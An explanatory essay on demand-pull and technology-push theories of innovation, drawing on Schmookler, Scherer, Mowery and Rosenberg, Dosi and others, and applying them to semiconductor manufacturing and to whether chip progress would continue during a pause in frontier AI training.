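# Demand-pull and technology-push theories of innovation applied to semiconductors

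## What it means for chip progress to depend on demand

Demand pull and technology push are the two classic explanations of where new technology comes from, and scholars have argued over them since the 1960s. Computer chips are a good test case because they have improved quickly for decades and because one industry, AI, now buys most of what some chip suppliers make.

Economists divide the life of a new technology into three stages: invention, the first working version of an idea; innovation, its arrival on the market; and diffusion, its spread among users. Many writers also use "innovation" for the whole sequence. The nanosheet transistor, a switch in which current runs through thin stacked sheets of silicon, illustrates the three stages. Researchers built working ones in laboratories years before any factory could make them by the billion. Innovation came when chipmakers put them into commercial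 production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, did so with its first version in 2025. Diffusion follows as more customers use them in their products.

Demand pull is the view that the size of the market for an improvement largely determines how much inventive effort goes into it. If buyers are willing to spend more on faster chips, firms will assign more engineers to them, and the improvements will come sooner. Technology push is the view that advances in science and technique largely determine what people invent and when. Firms can't sell a faster chip until someone has worked out how to make it, however much buyers would pay.

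Hardly anyone holds that demand alone or technology alone drives innovation. Chidamber and Kon (1994), in *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success*, examined eight key studies and judged the research as a whole inconclusive. A later review of the most influential articles, *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, confirmed a role for both. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes, and the balance may well differ between technologies or between parts of the same technology.

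Whether chip progress depends on demand matters to a dispute about AI policy over the hardware overhang argument. Suppose governments halt the training of more capable AI models for some years and then lift the halt. Chips keep getting better and cheaper in the meantime, so developers can train with far more computing power after the halt than before it. AI capabilities could then jump in a short time, which might be more dangerous than steady growth.

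The second step carries an assumption about demand. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an essay from a research project on the future of AI, points out that the argument needs hardware to progress just as if no pause had happened, although AI developers are among the main customers for that hardware. (The phrase also has an older meaning. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* it refers to a world that already holds plenty of computing hardware by the time somebody writes the software for powerful AI, with no halt involved.)

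### How a chip comes about

Making a chip involves design, fabrication, and then assembly, testing and packaging. The process often takes more than 1,000 steps, with 70 or more border crossings before the chip reaches its buyer, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021). Some firms, such as Intel, both design and make chips. It is also common for a "fabless" company to design and sell chips but pay a foundry to manufacture them. Most AI accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need, are made this second way. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design them, and TSMC fabricates nearly all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

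The designers decide how the arithmetic units and the wiring between them fit together, describe this as a logical model, and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the policy institute IAPS, estimates that this work takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip. The foundry then prints the layout onto a disc of silicon. It lays down a film, coats it with a chemical that reacts to light, shines light through a patterned plate, and etches the pattern into the film. It repeats these steps for each layer, and a chip may have dozens.

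Foundries buy their machines from tool makers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex one, the EUV lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. High-bandwidth memory is also essential. It consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins it with the processor in one package.

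A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, consisting of a specific process and its design rules. Newer nodes generally give smaller transistors that switch faster and use less power. According to WikiChip, an online reference work on chips, node names such as "2 nanometre" once referred to a dimension on the chip, but the number no longer has that exact meaning. Designers have to choose a node before they can lay out a chip, because the foundry supplies a kit of data and rules that applies to only one of its processes. A designer whose idea needs a new node therefore has to wait for the foundry to finish it, and the foundry may in turn be waiting for a machine.

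Research is spread along the chain in much the same way. Tool makers work on light sources, optics and precision machinery. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, on sales of €32.7 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Foundries work on transistor structures and on processes for making them with few defects. TSMC spent NT$246 billion on research in 2025, between six and seven percent of its revenue. Memory makers develop denser and faster stacks. Designers look for better ways to organize calculations, including number formats with fewer digits, which let the same silicon do more operations per second. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive put the company's spending on modern chip architectures and designs at more than $10 billion. Firms pay for most of this research themselves. American chip companies alone spent $76.8 billion on research in 2025, about 18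 percent of their sales, according to LaRocca (2026), *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*.

AI money reaches these firms very unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. They used only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies, the processors made on leading-edge nodes. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers used the rest. On these figures, a collapse in AI spending would eliminate most orders for high-bandwidth memory, but most of the customers for a new process node would remain. Tool makers are affected less directly because they sell to chip manufacturers, and their sales depend on how much factory capacity those manufacturers add. SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' trade association, put those sales at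 $135.1 billion in 2025.

### Four things that go by the name of hardware progress

People who say "hardware will keep improving" can mean at least four different things, and much confusion about overhang comes from mixing them up.

Chip progress can mean growth in knowledge of how to make better chips, including processes and designs that nobody can buy yet. In 2025, TSMC was still developing its A16 and A14 nodes, and no accelerator on the market used them, but they had already added to this knowledge.

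Another measure is production cost per operation, which is the cost of manufacturing a chip divided by the computation it can do. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the processor silicon of this recent Nvidia accelerator at $900. Memory costs $2,900, packaging costs $1,100, and packages that fail their tests add roughly $1,000 to the cost of each good one. The total excludes research spending. A rise in memory prices can thus increase production cost even in a year when engineers have learned a lot.

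Price-performance is the amount of computation per dollar of the price the buyer pays. Nvidia's B200 sells for a reported $30,000 to $40,000, five or six times what it costs to make, so price can diverge widely from production cost. Over long periods, price-performance has improved a great deal. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

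Finally, installed compute is the total capacity of the chips in place. It can grow because chips get better or because factories make more of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, projects that installed compute will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, with more of that growth coming from higher production (a factor of 1.65) than from better chips (a factor of 1.35).

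A hypothetical example shows how far the four can diverge. In it, a single firm sells one kind of AI chip, chips never wear out, and the speed of the best chip anyone can make is a rough measure of knowledge.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 (boom) | Year 3 (slump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the best chip (units) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Production cost per chip | $4,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Production cost per unit of speed | $4 | $3 | $3 |
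| Price per chip | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Price per unit of speed | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| Chips sold in the year | 1 million | 2 million | 250,000 |
| Installed compute (units) | 1 billion | 5 billion | 5.5 billion |

In the boom year, knowledge doubles and production cost per unit falls by a quarter. Buyers get none of the savings, because they are competing for scarce chips and the firm has no need to lower its price. Installed compute still grows fivefold. In the slump, knowledge and production cost stay the same, but the firm halves its price to find customers, so price-performance doubles. Installed compute grows by only a tenth. Someone who tracked only price-performance would wrongly conclude that the technology stagnated in the boom and advanced rapidly in the slump.

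Something like the boom year happened in 2023. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold over that year, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Yet price-performance, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money buyers spent on them, rose by only 6 percent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024. Companies were buying many more chips of about the same value for money. Price-performance then began to double yearly as spending moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. This was partly diffusion, since the average kept rising for several quarters after the first Blackwell chips went on sale.

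The chip prices in the same data are not all directly comparable. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the H100's 2025 price. But Google did not sell the chip, so Epoch AI priced it at what Google paid its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. The gap therefore reflects Nvidia's profit margin as well as differences in engineering.

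### A test for dependence on AI spending

Economists call a quantity exogenous if it does not respond to what happens in the part of the economy under study, and endogenous if it does. In the case of AI and chips, a quantity is exogenous to AI spending if it would follow the same path even if AI spending fell by half tomorrow.

If AI companies bought fewer chips, installed compute would fall below its trend almost automatically. Chips already in data centres would keep running, but growth comes from new purchases, which are large compared with the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. Price-performance would also change, but the direction is hard to predict. Sellers who had been charging scarcity prices might cut them, as in the example's slump year, while buyers might delay moving to the newest generation.

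The effect of lower demand on production cost is harder to predict. Heavy demand for AI chips raised memory prices in 2025, including for phones and cars, so memory would probably get cheaper if demand halved. But manufacturers get better at a new process partly by running it, and fewer orders would give them less practice. Early Blackwell packages, for example, failed often, and the failure rate has since fallen.

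If AI spending fell, technical knowledge would probably advance along close to the same path for a year or two, because design teams are in the middle of projects and TSMC is developing A14 for smartphones and general high-performance computing as well as for AI. Over ten years, less AI money could mean smaller research budgets and fewer engineers throughout the supply chain. But other customers might keep the budgets up, in which case progress would depend on demand for chips but not much on AI.

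Past trends alone cannot show whether chip progress depends on demand. Price-performance improved by about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, and extending that trend through a training halt assumes that hardware progress is exogenous. But spending on the chips behind the estimate rose about sixteenfold over the same period, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. We would expect a steady trend if spending made no difference, but rising spending might also have sustained it. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, hardware progress is endogenous because investment in research improves hardware efficiency, so a different path of investment leads to different chips.

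A halt to training more capable frontier models would still let companies buy chips to run the models they already had, so spending might fall by much less than the half assumed in the test. It could fall by more than half if investors lost interest in AI altogether.

Someone who believes in technology push can still accept that installed compute depends on AI spending, since both sides agree that customers decide how many chips to buy. "Push" therefore does not mean the same thing as "exogenous". The two sides disagree about whether demand affects the growth of knowledge about how to make better chips. A fall in AI spending would slow that growth only if chip firms cut research when sales drop and the research they cut would have produced better chips. Demand-pull theorists expect both. Technology-push theorists have most reason to doubt the second, because they think the next improvement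 depends on a discovery, which a bigger budget may do little to bring forward.

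## The demand-pull view that inventors follow the market

Demand-pull theorists treat invention as a business decision. In their view, people invent, or pay others to invent, when they expect the result to earn more than it costs, and earnings depend on what buyers want and how many buyers there are. In *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of the early literature, Nelson (1959) stressed that the prospect of profit strongly motivates inventors. Nelson also considered science important because it changes what an invention costs to make.

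The British economist John Hicks had made a similar argument in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He called a change in the relative prices of inputs "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that saves on whatever has become expensive. If wages rise faster than the cost of machinery, for example, firms will look for machines that replace workers. In *Localized and Biased Technologies*, Acemoglu (2014) thinks Hicks was probably the first to discuss what economists now call induced innovation, which is innovation whose rate or direction responds to prices, demand or scarcity.

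Zvi Griliches followed Hicks's argument with data on hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and which yields 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. Breeders had a workable method by 1918, but a given hybrid suits only places with a similar growing season, so each region needed its own. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) explained the order in which regions got their hybrids by the profit that seed companies could expect there, which depended on how densely farmers planted corn and on the cost of developing and marketing a local hybrid.

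Griliches recounted in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that researchers made the main breakthrough in hybrid corn in Connecticut, but companies first sold the seed in the heart of the Corn Belt, where most of the buyers were. Hybrids covered a tenth of the corn land in parts of Iowa by 1936, but in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The rank correlation between a region's market density and its date of entry was 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where 1 would mean that companies entered regions exactly in order of density. The timing depended on public research as well as profit. The Southeast got hybrids late partly because its public experiment stations produced few useful ones until the mid-1940s, while the stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin did far more than the importance of corn in their states would suggest.

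Hybrid corn is good evidence that profit guides the adaptation of an existing method, but not that farmers' demand produced the method. The closest parallel in chips is probably designing a new accelerator for a process that a foundry already offers.

### Schmookler's premises and the railway evidence

Jacob Schmookler, an economist at the University of Minnesota, extended the argument to invention. In his 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth*, which Acemoglu and Linn (2003) quote in *Market Size in Innovation*, he called invention "largely an economic activity which, like other economic activities, is pursued for gain". He titled two of the book's chapters "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market".

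Schmookler's theory rests on two premises, according to a later re-test, Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982). The first is that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible, so inventors can turn to whatever pays. The second is that larger markets attract more inventive activity, partly because an invention earns more there and partly because more people work with the product and run into its problems. The theory needs both premises. If only a few hundred people could improve a lithography machine, a bigger market might raise their pay without producing many more improvements.

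Schmookler accepted that science played a part in invention. He thought chemical, electronics and machinery firms had richer knowledge to draw on than others, but that they could apply it in many industries and would choose those where demand was high. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he compared science to "a book on a reference shelf", which inventors take down when they need it. His assistants listed roughly 1,000 important inventions in railways, farming, papermaking and oil refining, and noted anything in the literature about what prompted each one. Where they found a reason, it was almost always an industrial problem. A scientific discovery was the direct stimulus in only one or two cases. But they found no reason for most of the inventions, and a discovery can make an invention possible without prompting it.

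The most detailed evidence comes from railways. Over roughly a century, American railway patents, investment and share prices rose and fell together in long swings. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents usually reached their peaks and troughs one to three years after investment did. Because the patent office took a year or two to grant a patent, Schmookler concluded only that invention and investment had moved at about the same time.

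This leaves open the possibility that inventions caused the investment, which Schmookler argued against on the basis of timing. If each wave of inventions had set off the next wave of investment, investment should have peaked in the 1920s rather than around 1910. Growth in rail traffic and employment also generally turned one to seven years before investment did, which suggests that railways bought equipment because they were short of capacity. He then checked whether major inventions came before investment, using a list of about 250 and deliberately dating the swings to favour this idea. They still led investment at only six turning points, followed it at six and tied with it at two.

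Major American inventions also clustered around markets between 1790 and 1865. *Schemes of Practical Utility*, a study of great inventors from that period, found them concentrated in southern New England and New York, where cheap transport had expanded trade. These places probably also had more machinery and skilled mechanics, so technical knowledge may explain some of the clustering.

Schmookler's other industries fit the demand-pull view less well. Oil refining grew first with demand for kerosene and then with demand for petrol, but in the first period important inventions came before investment. In papermaking, he thought major inventions might be driving investment. Farm patents declined after about 1915 even though investment in farm machinery rose gradually. He also accepted that the inventions that establish an industry must come before investment in it. His argument is therefore stronger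 for improvements to existing products, such as a faster accelerator, than for new ones.

Schmookler sometimes claimed more than this. In *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity* (1962), he described "a chronic tendency of technology to lag behind demand" and wrote that the demand might be only latent. Latent demand is hard to observe. The economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg later criticised demand-pull research for using "demand" so loosely that almost any successful invention would fit.

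### Comparing industries

Schmookler's strongest statistical evidence came from comparing industries. He took up to 23 industries, including sugar, glass, railways and textiles, and counted the patents on capital goods (equipment used in production) that each could use, regardless of who had invented them. Between 1936 and 1950, industries that invested more had more such patents, and differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents (an r² of 0.85 to 0.92). In logarithms the coefficient was close to one, so an industry with twice the investment had about twice the patents. If investment caused the patents, this coefficient would be the market-size elasticity, the percentage change in innovation that follows a one percent change in market size.

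The fit was far worse, with an r² of about 0.43, when Schmookler sorted large corporations' patents by the industry that had made the invention and compared them with that industry's sales. His explanation was that industries differ in how much knowledge they can draw on, which affects how much they invent, while demand determines which industries the inventions are for. In a hypothetical case, electronics firms and metalworking firms each sell $1 billion of equipment a year, but electronics firms obtain 90 patents and metalworking firms 10. Of those 100 patents, 60 are for railways, which invest $1.2 billion, and 40 are for paper mills, which invest $0.8 billion. Patents are then exactly proportional to investment when sorted by the industry that uses the invention, even though they are not proportional to sales when sorted by the industry that made it.

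Scherer saw two weaknesses in this comparison. The 23 industries overrepresented old ones such as lumber and clothing, and covered only 6 to 8 percent of American patents. The patents sorted by inventing industry also came from a different sample. He therefore collected 15,112 patents granted to 443 large corporations between June 1976 and March 1977, 61 percent of all patents that American industrial corporations received in that period. Four technically trained students read each patent and recorded which industry made the invention and which would use it. Excluding consumer goods and inventions with very broad uses left 8,875 patents with one to three identifiable user industries. Scherer scaled these up to allow for corporations outside the sample and compared them with 1974 spending across up to 245 manufacturing industries.

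| Patents counted | Compared with | r² | Coefficient in logarithms | r² in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital goods, by user | User's investment | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Materials, by user | User's purchases of materials | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Materials, by user | User's value added | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| All types, by inventing industry | Inventing industry's sales | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
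| All types, by inventing industry | Sales and type of technology | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Demand and capital goods inventions were still linked, but less closely than Schmookler had found. Patents also rose less than proportionally with investment. With a coefficient of 0.69, an industry with twice the investment has about 61 percent more patents. Car assembly, car parts and steel invested heavily but drew few inventions, and leaving out these three industries raised the r² from 0.54 to 0.65.

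The evidence for a contrast between users and inventors was weaker. In logarithms, the r² for capital goods by user (0.38) is hardly higher than for patents by inventing industry (0.35). When Scherer grouped the inventing industries into seven types of technology, the r² by inventing industry rose from 0.24 to 0.81. He estimated that an extra million dollars of sales was associated with about eight times as many patents in electronics as in mainly mechanical industries. These results support technology push at least as much as demand pull, and Scherer concluded that an adequate theory needs both.

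The same data did not support Hicks's view that rising wages lead firms to look for ways to save labour. Industries where wages had risen unusually fast did not attract more capital goods inventions.

The gap between capital goods and materials matters for chips because the supply chain contains both. Chipmakers buy lithography machines and etching tools as capital goods. A chip sold to a phone maker is a component, so an improvement to it would probably fall on the materials side of Scherer's division. He did not report on chips separately, so applying his results to them is an extrapolation. If the extrapolation holds, tool makers' inventions should follow chipmakers' investment in factories fairly closely, while inventions in the chips themselves should follow sales more loosely. Scherer also found that capital goods inventions sold to another industry tracked demand better (an r² of 0.58)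 than processes firms developed for their own use (0.44). ASML's machines are an example of capital goods sold to another industry, and much of TSMC's process research is for its own use.

AI accelerators are harder to classify, because a server maker buys them as components but the owner of a data centre buys the finished server as equipment. Scherer's regressions can't show which relationship applies, because all the user industries in them are manufacturers.

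### Why a larger market pays for more research

Patents aside, there is a simple economic reason to expect more research in larger markets. Schmookler pointed out that working out a given improvement costs the same however many units the firm goes on to sell, while the gain grows with sales. Suppose an improvement costs F to develop, has a probability p of working, and adds m to the profit on each of the N units that the firm expects to sell. The project is worth doing if

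p × m × N > F

A chip designer might consider a $500 million research project that is certain to work and would add $1,000 of profit per chip. The designer breaks even by selling 500,000 chips. At 2 million chips, the research costs $250 per chip and the designer gains $1.5 billion. At 250,000 chips, the research costs $2,000 per chip and the designer loses $250 million.

Firms usually have several projects to choose from. Say there are four, each of which would add $1,000 per chip, and they cost $100 million, $400 million, $900 million and $1.6 billion. If the designer expects to sell 500,000 chips, only the two cheapest are worth doing. At 1 million chips three are, and at 2 million all four are. Sales have quadrupled but the number of projects has only doubled, because the two cheapest were already worth doing at 500,000 chips, so the market-size elasticity is 0.5.

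Other assumptions give other elasticities. In Acemoglu and Linn's model of the drug industry, the firm with the best drug of its type earns a profit π per year until a rival overtakes it. Rivals spend z per year on research, and each dollar produces a better drug at a rate δ. With an interest rate r, being the leader is worth π/(r + δz), since the risk of being overtaken acts like additional interest. Firms keep adding research until a dollar of it brings in exactly a dollar of expected value:

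δπ/(r + δz) = 1, and therefore z = π − r/δ

Profit is proportional to what buyers spend, so research grows slightly faster than the market. This follows from the model's assumption that research gets no harder as firms do more of it.

A scientific advance can affect both calculations by raising p or δ, or by lowering F. If p is zero, no market is large enough to justify the project. The formula is therefore compatible with technology push, and the two camps disagree largely about whether p and F vary more than N in practice.

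Schmookler also noticed that demand changes how good an invention has to be. When an industry is buying equipment anyway, a new machine only needs to cost less to buy and run than other new machines. When it isn't, the cost of buying and running the new machine has to be lower than the cost of just running the machines already in place. Similarly, in a slump, a data centre owner with no plans to expand would replace working AI chips only if buying and running new ones cost less than the electricity and upkeep of the old ones.

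More inventions need not mean faster progress, though. Schmookler expected the average invention to save less per unit as an industry grew, because a firm with large sales can profit from small savings by applying them to many units. He also reported that he, Griliches and Barkev Sanders had each compared patents with productivity industry by industry and found no consistent relationship. This seriously limits how well his results apply to the hardware overhang argument, which depends on how much computation a dollar buys, not on how many patents chip firms obtain.

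### When prices and market size pull in different directions

According to the fixed-cost argument, research goes towards whatever sells in large quantities, whereas Hicks argued that it goes towards whatever is expensive, which is often something scarce. Acemoglu recounts that economists in the 1960s tried to build formal models of Hicks's idea but had trouble explaining who would pay for the research. They assumed perfect competition, in which prices leave no profit to cover research costs. In later models, inventors could cover those costs with profits from a temporary monopoly.

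Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, used a model of this kind to combine the two forces. The price effect encourages innovation that makes scarce inputs more productive, because their output sells for more. The market-size effect encourages innovation for abundant inputs, because there are more units for it to improve. Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of the other. In the version that Hémous and Olsen (2021) present in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, the reward for improving input 1 relative to input 2 is proportional to

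(quantity of input 1 / quantity of input 2)^((σ − 1)/σ)

if the existing technology and the difficulty of research stay the same. With σ = 2, the exponent is one half. Making input 1 four times as abundant doubles the relative reward for improving it, so market size wins. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, and the same change cuts the relative reward to a quarter. Input 1 has become so cheap that it is more profitable to improve the scarce input that goes with it.

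Both cases plausibly occur in chips. An accelerator needs processor silicon and high-bandwidth memory, and neither can easily replace the other. If processors became plentiful while memory stayed scarce, the model would predict that research shifts towards memory. Two accelerators that can run the same AI models are much closer substitutes, so the model predicts more research on the one that already sells better.

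A lead of this sort can sustain itself. Hémous and Olsen describe how this happens in energy, where clean and dirty sources are substitutes. A better component for a fossil-fuel power plant has a far larger market than a better component for a solar panel, so without government intervention researchers keep improving the dirty technology and its lead grows. The model assumes a fixed number of scientists who can move between the two technologies. If chip engineers are similarly scarce and mobile, a fall in AI spending would send some of them to work on phones, cars and ordinary servers, and improvements specific to AI accelerators would slow the most.

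## The technology-push view that knowledge sets what can be invented

Schmookler assumed that inventors can apply their skills to whatever pays. Technology-push theorists doubt this, because existing knowledge makes some inventions cheap to develop, others very expensive and many impossible.

Economists used to take a version of this view for granted. In *Science, invention, and economic growth* (1976, first published in 1974), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg recalled that most of them had treated technological change as exogenous, with its own internal laws. Joseph Schumpeter, for example, thought that new technologies set off waves of investment, the reverse of Schmookler's account of the railways. Opinion changed after the Second World War, when companies and governments spent heavily on research into chosen problems, sometimes with conspicuous success.

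### Demand that went unmet for centuries

Rosenberg (1974), in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth*, argued that Schmookler had given demand too much weight. On his reading, Schmookler claimed that, given the state of science, the supply of inventions is perfectly elastic at the same price in every industry. Buyers could then have as many inventions as they would pay for without the cost of each one rising, and an invention would cost no more in medicine than in papermaking. Rosenberg replied that branches of science and practical knowledge develop at different times, so inventions are not equally possible in all industries.

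Medicine is a clear example of demand going unmet until the necessary knowledge existed. People have always wanted cures, and the rich paid physicians well for treatments that mostly didn't work. Anatomists learned a great deal about the body from the sixteenth century onwards, yet in 1850 physicians could cure little more than Galen could in the second century. Progress came quickly once researchers had traced diseases to particular microbes. Flight has a similar history. Leonardo da Vinci sketched flying machines in the 1480s, but the Wright brothers did not make a powered flight until 1903, when they had years of glider experiments behind them and a petrol engine light enough to carry.

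A research project is worthwhile if p × m × N > F. The market for a cure, N, was enormous throughout, but the probability of success, p, was close to zero. A cure worth $10 billion with a one-in-a-billion chance of success justifies spending only $10 on the search. Because the demand was there all along, it can't explain why the cures arrived when they did.

A more recent case is high-fructose corn syrup, which gave American food companies a cheaper domestic substitute for sugar. In a 1976 history, Casey traced it through records from 1932 to 1972 and found that it came from medical research on cell metabolism, although its very high commercial payoff makes it look like a response to market demand. Chidamber and Kon, who describe Casey's history, suspect that demand-pull findings are so common partly because most studies cover much shorter periods.

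These cases show that missing knowledge can hold back an invention for a very long time, but not that it is holding back the next generation of chips. Engineers already know roughly how to build that generation, and the open question is how much sooner they would finish with more money.

### Paradigms and trajectories

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) offered a theory of why technologies keep improving in one direction. He criticized both classic views, arguing that demand-pull theorists treated technical progress as a choice from a set of available technologies without explaining where the set came from, and that technology-push theorists left out economic activity.

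Dosi borrowed the idea of a paradigm from the history of science. A technological paradigm is engineers' shared understanding of which problems are worth solving, which scientific principles to use and which materials to work with. A technological trajectory is the path of improvement that results from solving those problems. The paradigm also makes engineers neglect alternatives, since their training, tools and suppliers all fit the existing approach. Dosi's 1983 doctoral thesis applied his theory to the semiconductor industry.

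Transistor scaling fits the theory well. For decades, each new process node shrank a transistor's dimensions to about 0.7 times their previous size, which halved its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If engineers lowered the voltage by the same factor, each transistor also switched about 1.4 times as fast and used about half the power. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them faster without getting hotter.

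Around the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much because transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off. They kept using silicon transistors but put several processors on one chip, and later changed the transistor's shape, first to thin vertical fins and then to nanosheets. Buyers had asked for faster and cheaper computing, which many technologies might in principle have provided. The paradigm determined which specific engineering problems engineers worked on to provide it.

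In Dosi's theory, markets still help select which of several possible paradigms becomes established, and they then reward progress along its trajectory. Demand can therefore affect how fast chips improve, even if engineers' shared knowledge largely determines what kinds of improvement they pursue.

### Mowery and Rosenberg's critique

By the late 1970s several surveys of individual innovations had concluded that demand mattered most. In 1969 Myers and Marquis interviewed people in firms about successful innovations and reported that market factors were the main reason for 45 percent of them, manufacturing needs for 30 percent and a technical opportunity for 21 percent. In 1974 Utterback combined several such studies and found that demand had motivated 60 to 80 percent of the innovations.

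Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed this literature and judged many of its conclusions invalid. Their main complaint was that the surveys confused human needs, which are practically unlimited, with market demand, the quantity people will buy at each price. Myers and Marquis concluded that three-quarters of innovations were responses to demand by adding the manufacturing cases to the market ones, but a factory manager may want a cheaper process whether or not customers are buying more.

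Mowery and Rosenberg therefore set a stricter test. To show demand pull, a researcher should find a shift in the demand curve that the firm faces. Suppose buyers want 1 million AI accelerators a year at $20,000 each. If a new use for AI appears, they might want 2 million at the same price. This shift in demand could lead firms to do more research. If engineers instead find a cheaper way to make the chips, the price might fall to $10,000, and buyers might then take 2 million. Unit sales double in both cases, but in the second the innovation caused the extra sales. A researcher who surveys firms only on whether the innovation met a demand will get the answer "yes" both times.

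The surveys also relied on what people said once they knew which projects had succeeded. Langrish and colleagues, who studied winners of a British award for innovation in 1972, admitted that this was unreliable. When they gave each other the same sets of facts and asked where the innovation had originated, they came up with different answers.

The studies addressed different questions. Some were about invention, and others were about commercial success or the spread of existing products. Project SAPPHO, a British study from 1974, paired successful innovations with failures aimed at the same market and found that the successful firms paid more attention to users. Because both products in each pair faced the same market, the comparison can't show what effect a larger market would have had. Two of the four leading factors in SAPPHO, a firm's research strength and its contacts with outside scientists,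 were technical.

Mowery and Rosenberg thought innovation required both demand and technological knowledge, so demand was necessary but not sufficient. They worried that governments would cut basic research if persuaded that market demand would produce whatever inventions were needed.

### How much of the critique reaches Schmookler and Scherer

The objections about loose definitions and unreliable memories mostly do not apply to the statistical studies by Schmookler and Scherer, which measured demand in dollars of investment or sales and identified inventions from patent records. The objections apply more strongly to Schmookler's list of important inventions, which relied on reasons reported in the literature, and to his remarks about latent demand.

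The objection about shifts in demand applies to both economists. How much buyers invest depends on the quality and price of the equipment as well as on how much they need it. An industry offered many excellent new machines would probably buy a lot of them, so it would have both high investment and many patents even if demand had not prompted the inventions.

The timing in Scherer's data does not settle whether investment or invention came first. The patents in his sample date on average from October 1976. Allowing 19 months for the patent office and nine between invention and application puts the inventions in about mid-1974. They matched investment in 1974 better than investment in 1972 or 1973, so there was no sign of a lag between demand and invention. Scherer suggested that this was chance, or that inventors anticipate demand. The match could also arise if invention influenced investment,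 or if both had a common cause.

He came closer to the stricter test when he added the growth of each user industry's output between 1967 and 1972. Faster-growing industries attracted more capital goods inventions, but the share of variation explained rose only from 54.4 to 56.7 percent. Output growth is also an imperfect measure of shifting demand, because output can grow when production gets cheaper.

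Another weakness of patent data is that a failed search usually leaves no patent. Rosenberg wanted economists to study failures because they show where people tried to meet a demand and could not. Scherer's sample does at least include 31 industries that attracted no capital goods inventions.

### The reply from the demand side

Schmookler answered the argument about long-unmet needs by suggesting that even an old demand may have become stronger shortly before someone invents a way to satisfy it. This is plausible for AI chips, which had buyers long before 2023 but far more afterwards. It is hard to believe for medicine, because people's desire to be healthy did not surge before the discovery of microbes.

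A better reply is that people can pay for knowledge as well as for products. If a large market leads firms to fund research into light sources or new materials, demand can raise the chance of success that technology-push theorists treat as given. The postwar research budgets that Rosenberg described are evidence that this happens, although research funding could not have produced an antibiotic in 1600.

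The two positions are also compatible if demand increases research while good ideas become scarcer. *Endogenous productivity of demand-induced R&D*, a study of the drug industry, combines Schmookler's claim with David Ricardo's argument about diminishing returns. When demand grows faster than the supply of ideas, firms pursue more expensive ideas, and each dollar of research yields fewer new drugs. The drug industry's record fits this account. If chips are similar, a fall in demand would reduce research more than progress, because firms would drop their least productive projects first.

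### Accounts in which demand and knowledge interact

Most later writers gave up the idea that innovation starts at one end, with either science or the market, and runs to the other. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, argued that linear models badly misrepresent cause and effect. The central chain of their alternative, the chain-linked model of 1986, runs from a potential market to a basic design, then to detailed design and testing, production, and sales. Problems at any stage send people back to earlier ones, and customers' complaints feed into the next design.

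Research runs alongside the whole chain. Engineers first try to solve a problem with what is already known, and turn to new research only when that fails. If an accelerator overheats in testing, its designers might first rearrange the circuits, and ask for research on new cooling materials only if that isn't enough. Sometimes a scientific discovery starts a new chain by itself. In this model, a slump in sales reduces budgets and also leaves fewer new designs to test and fewer customers to find faults in them.

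In 2012 Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona applied statistical mapping techniques to the most influential articles on the subject. Their review, *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, stressed the competences that let a firm match a technology to a demand. It also distinguished outside sources of innovation from a firm's ability to absorb and use outside knowledge. A foundry needs this kind of competence to turn a published transistor design into a process that yields millions of working chips. The review maps what scholars have argued but has no new measurements of innovation.

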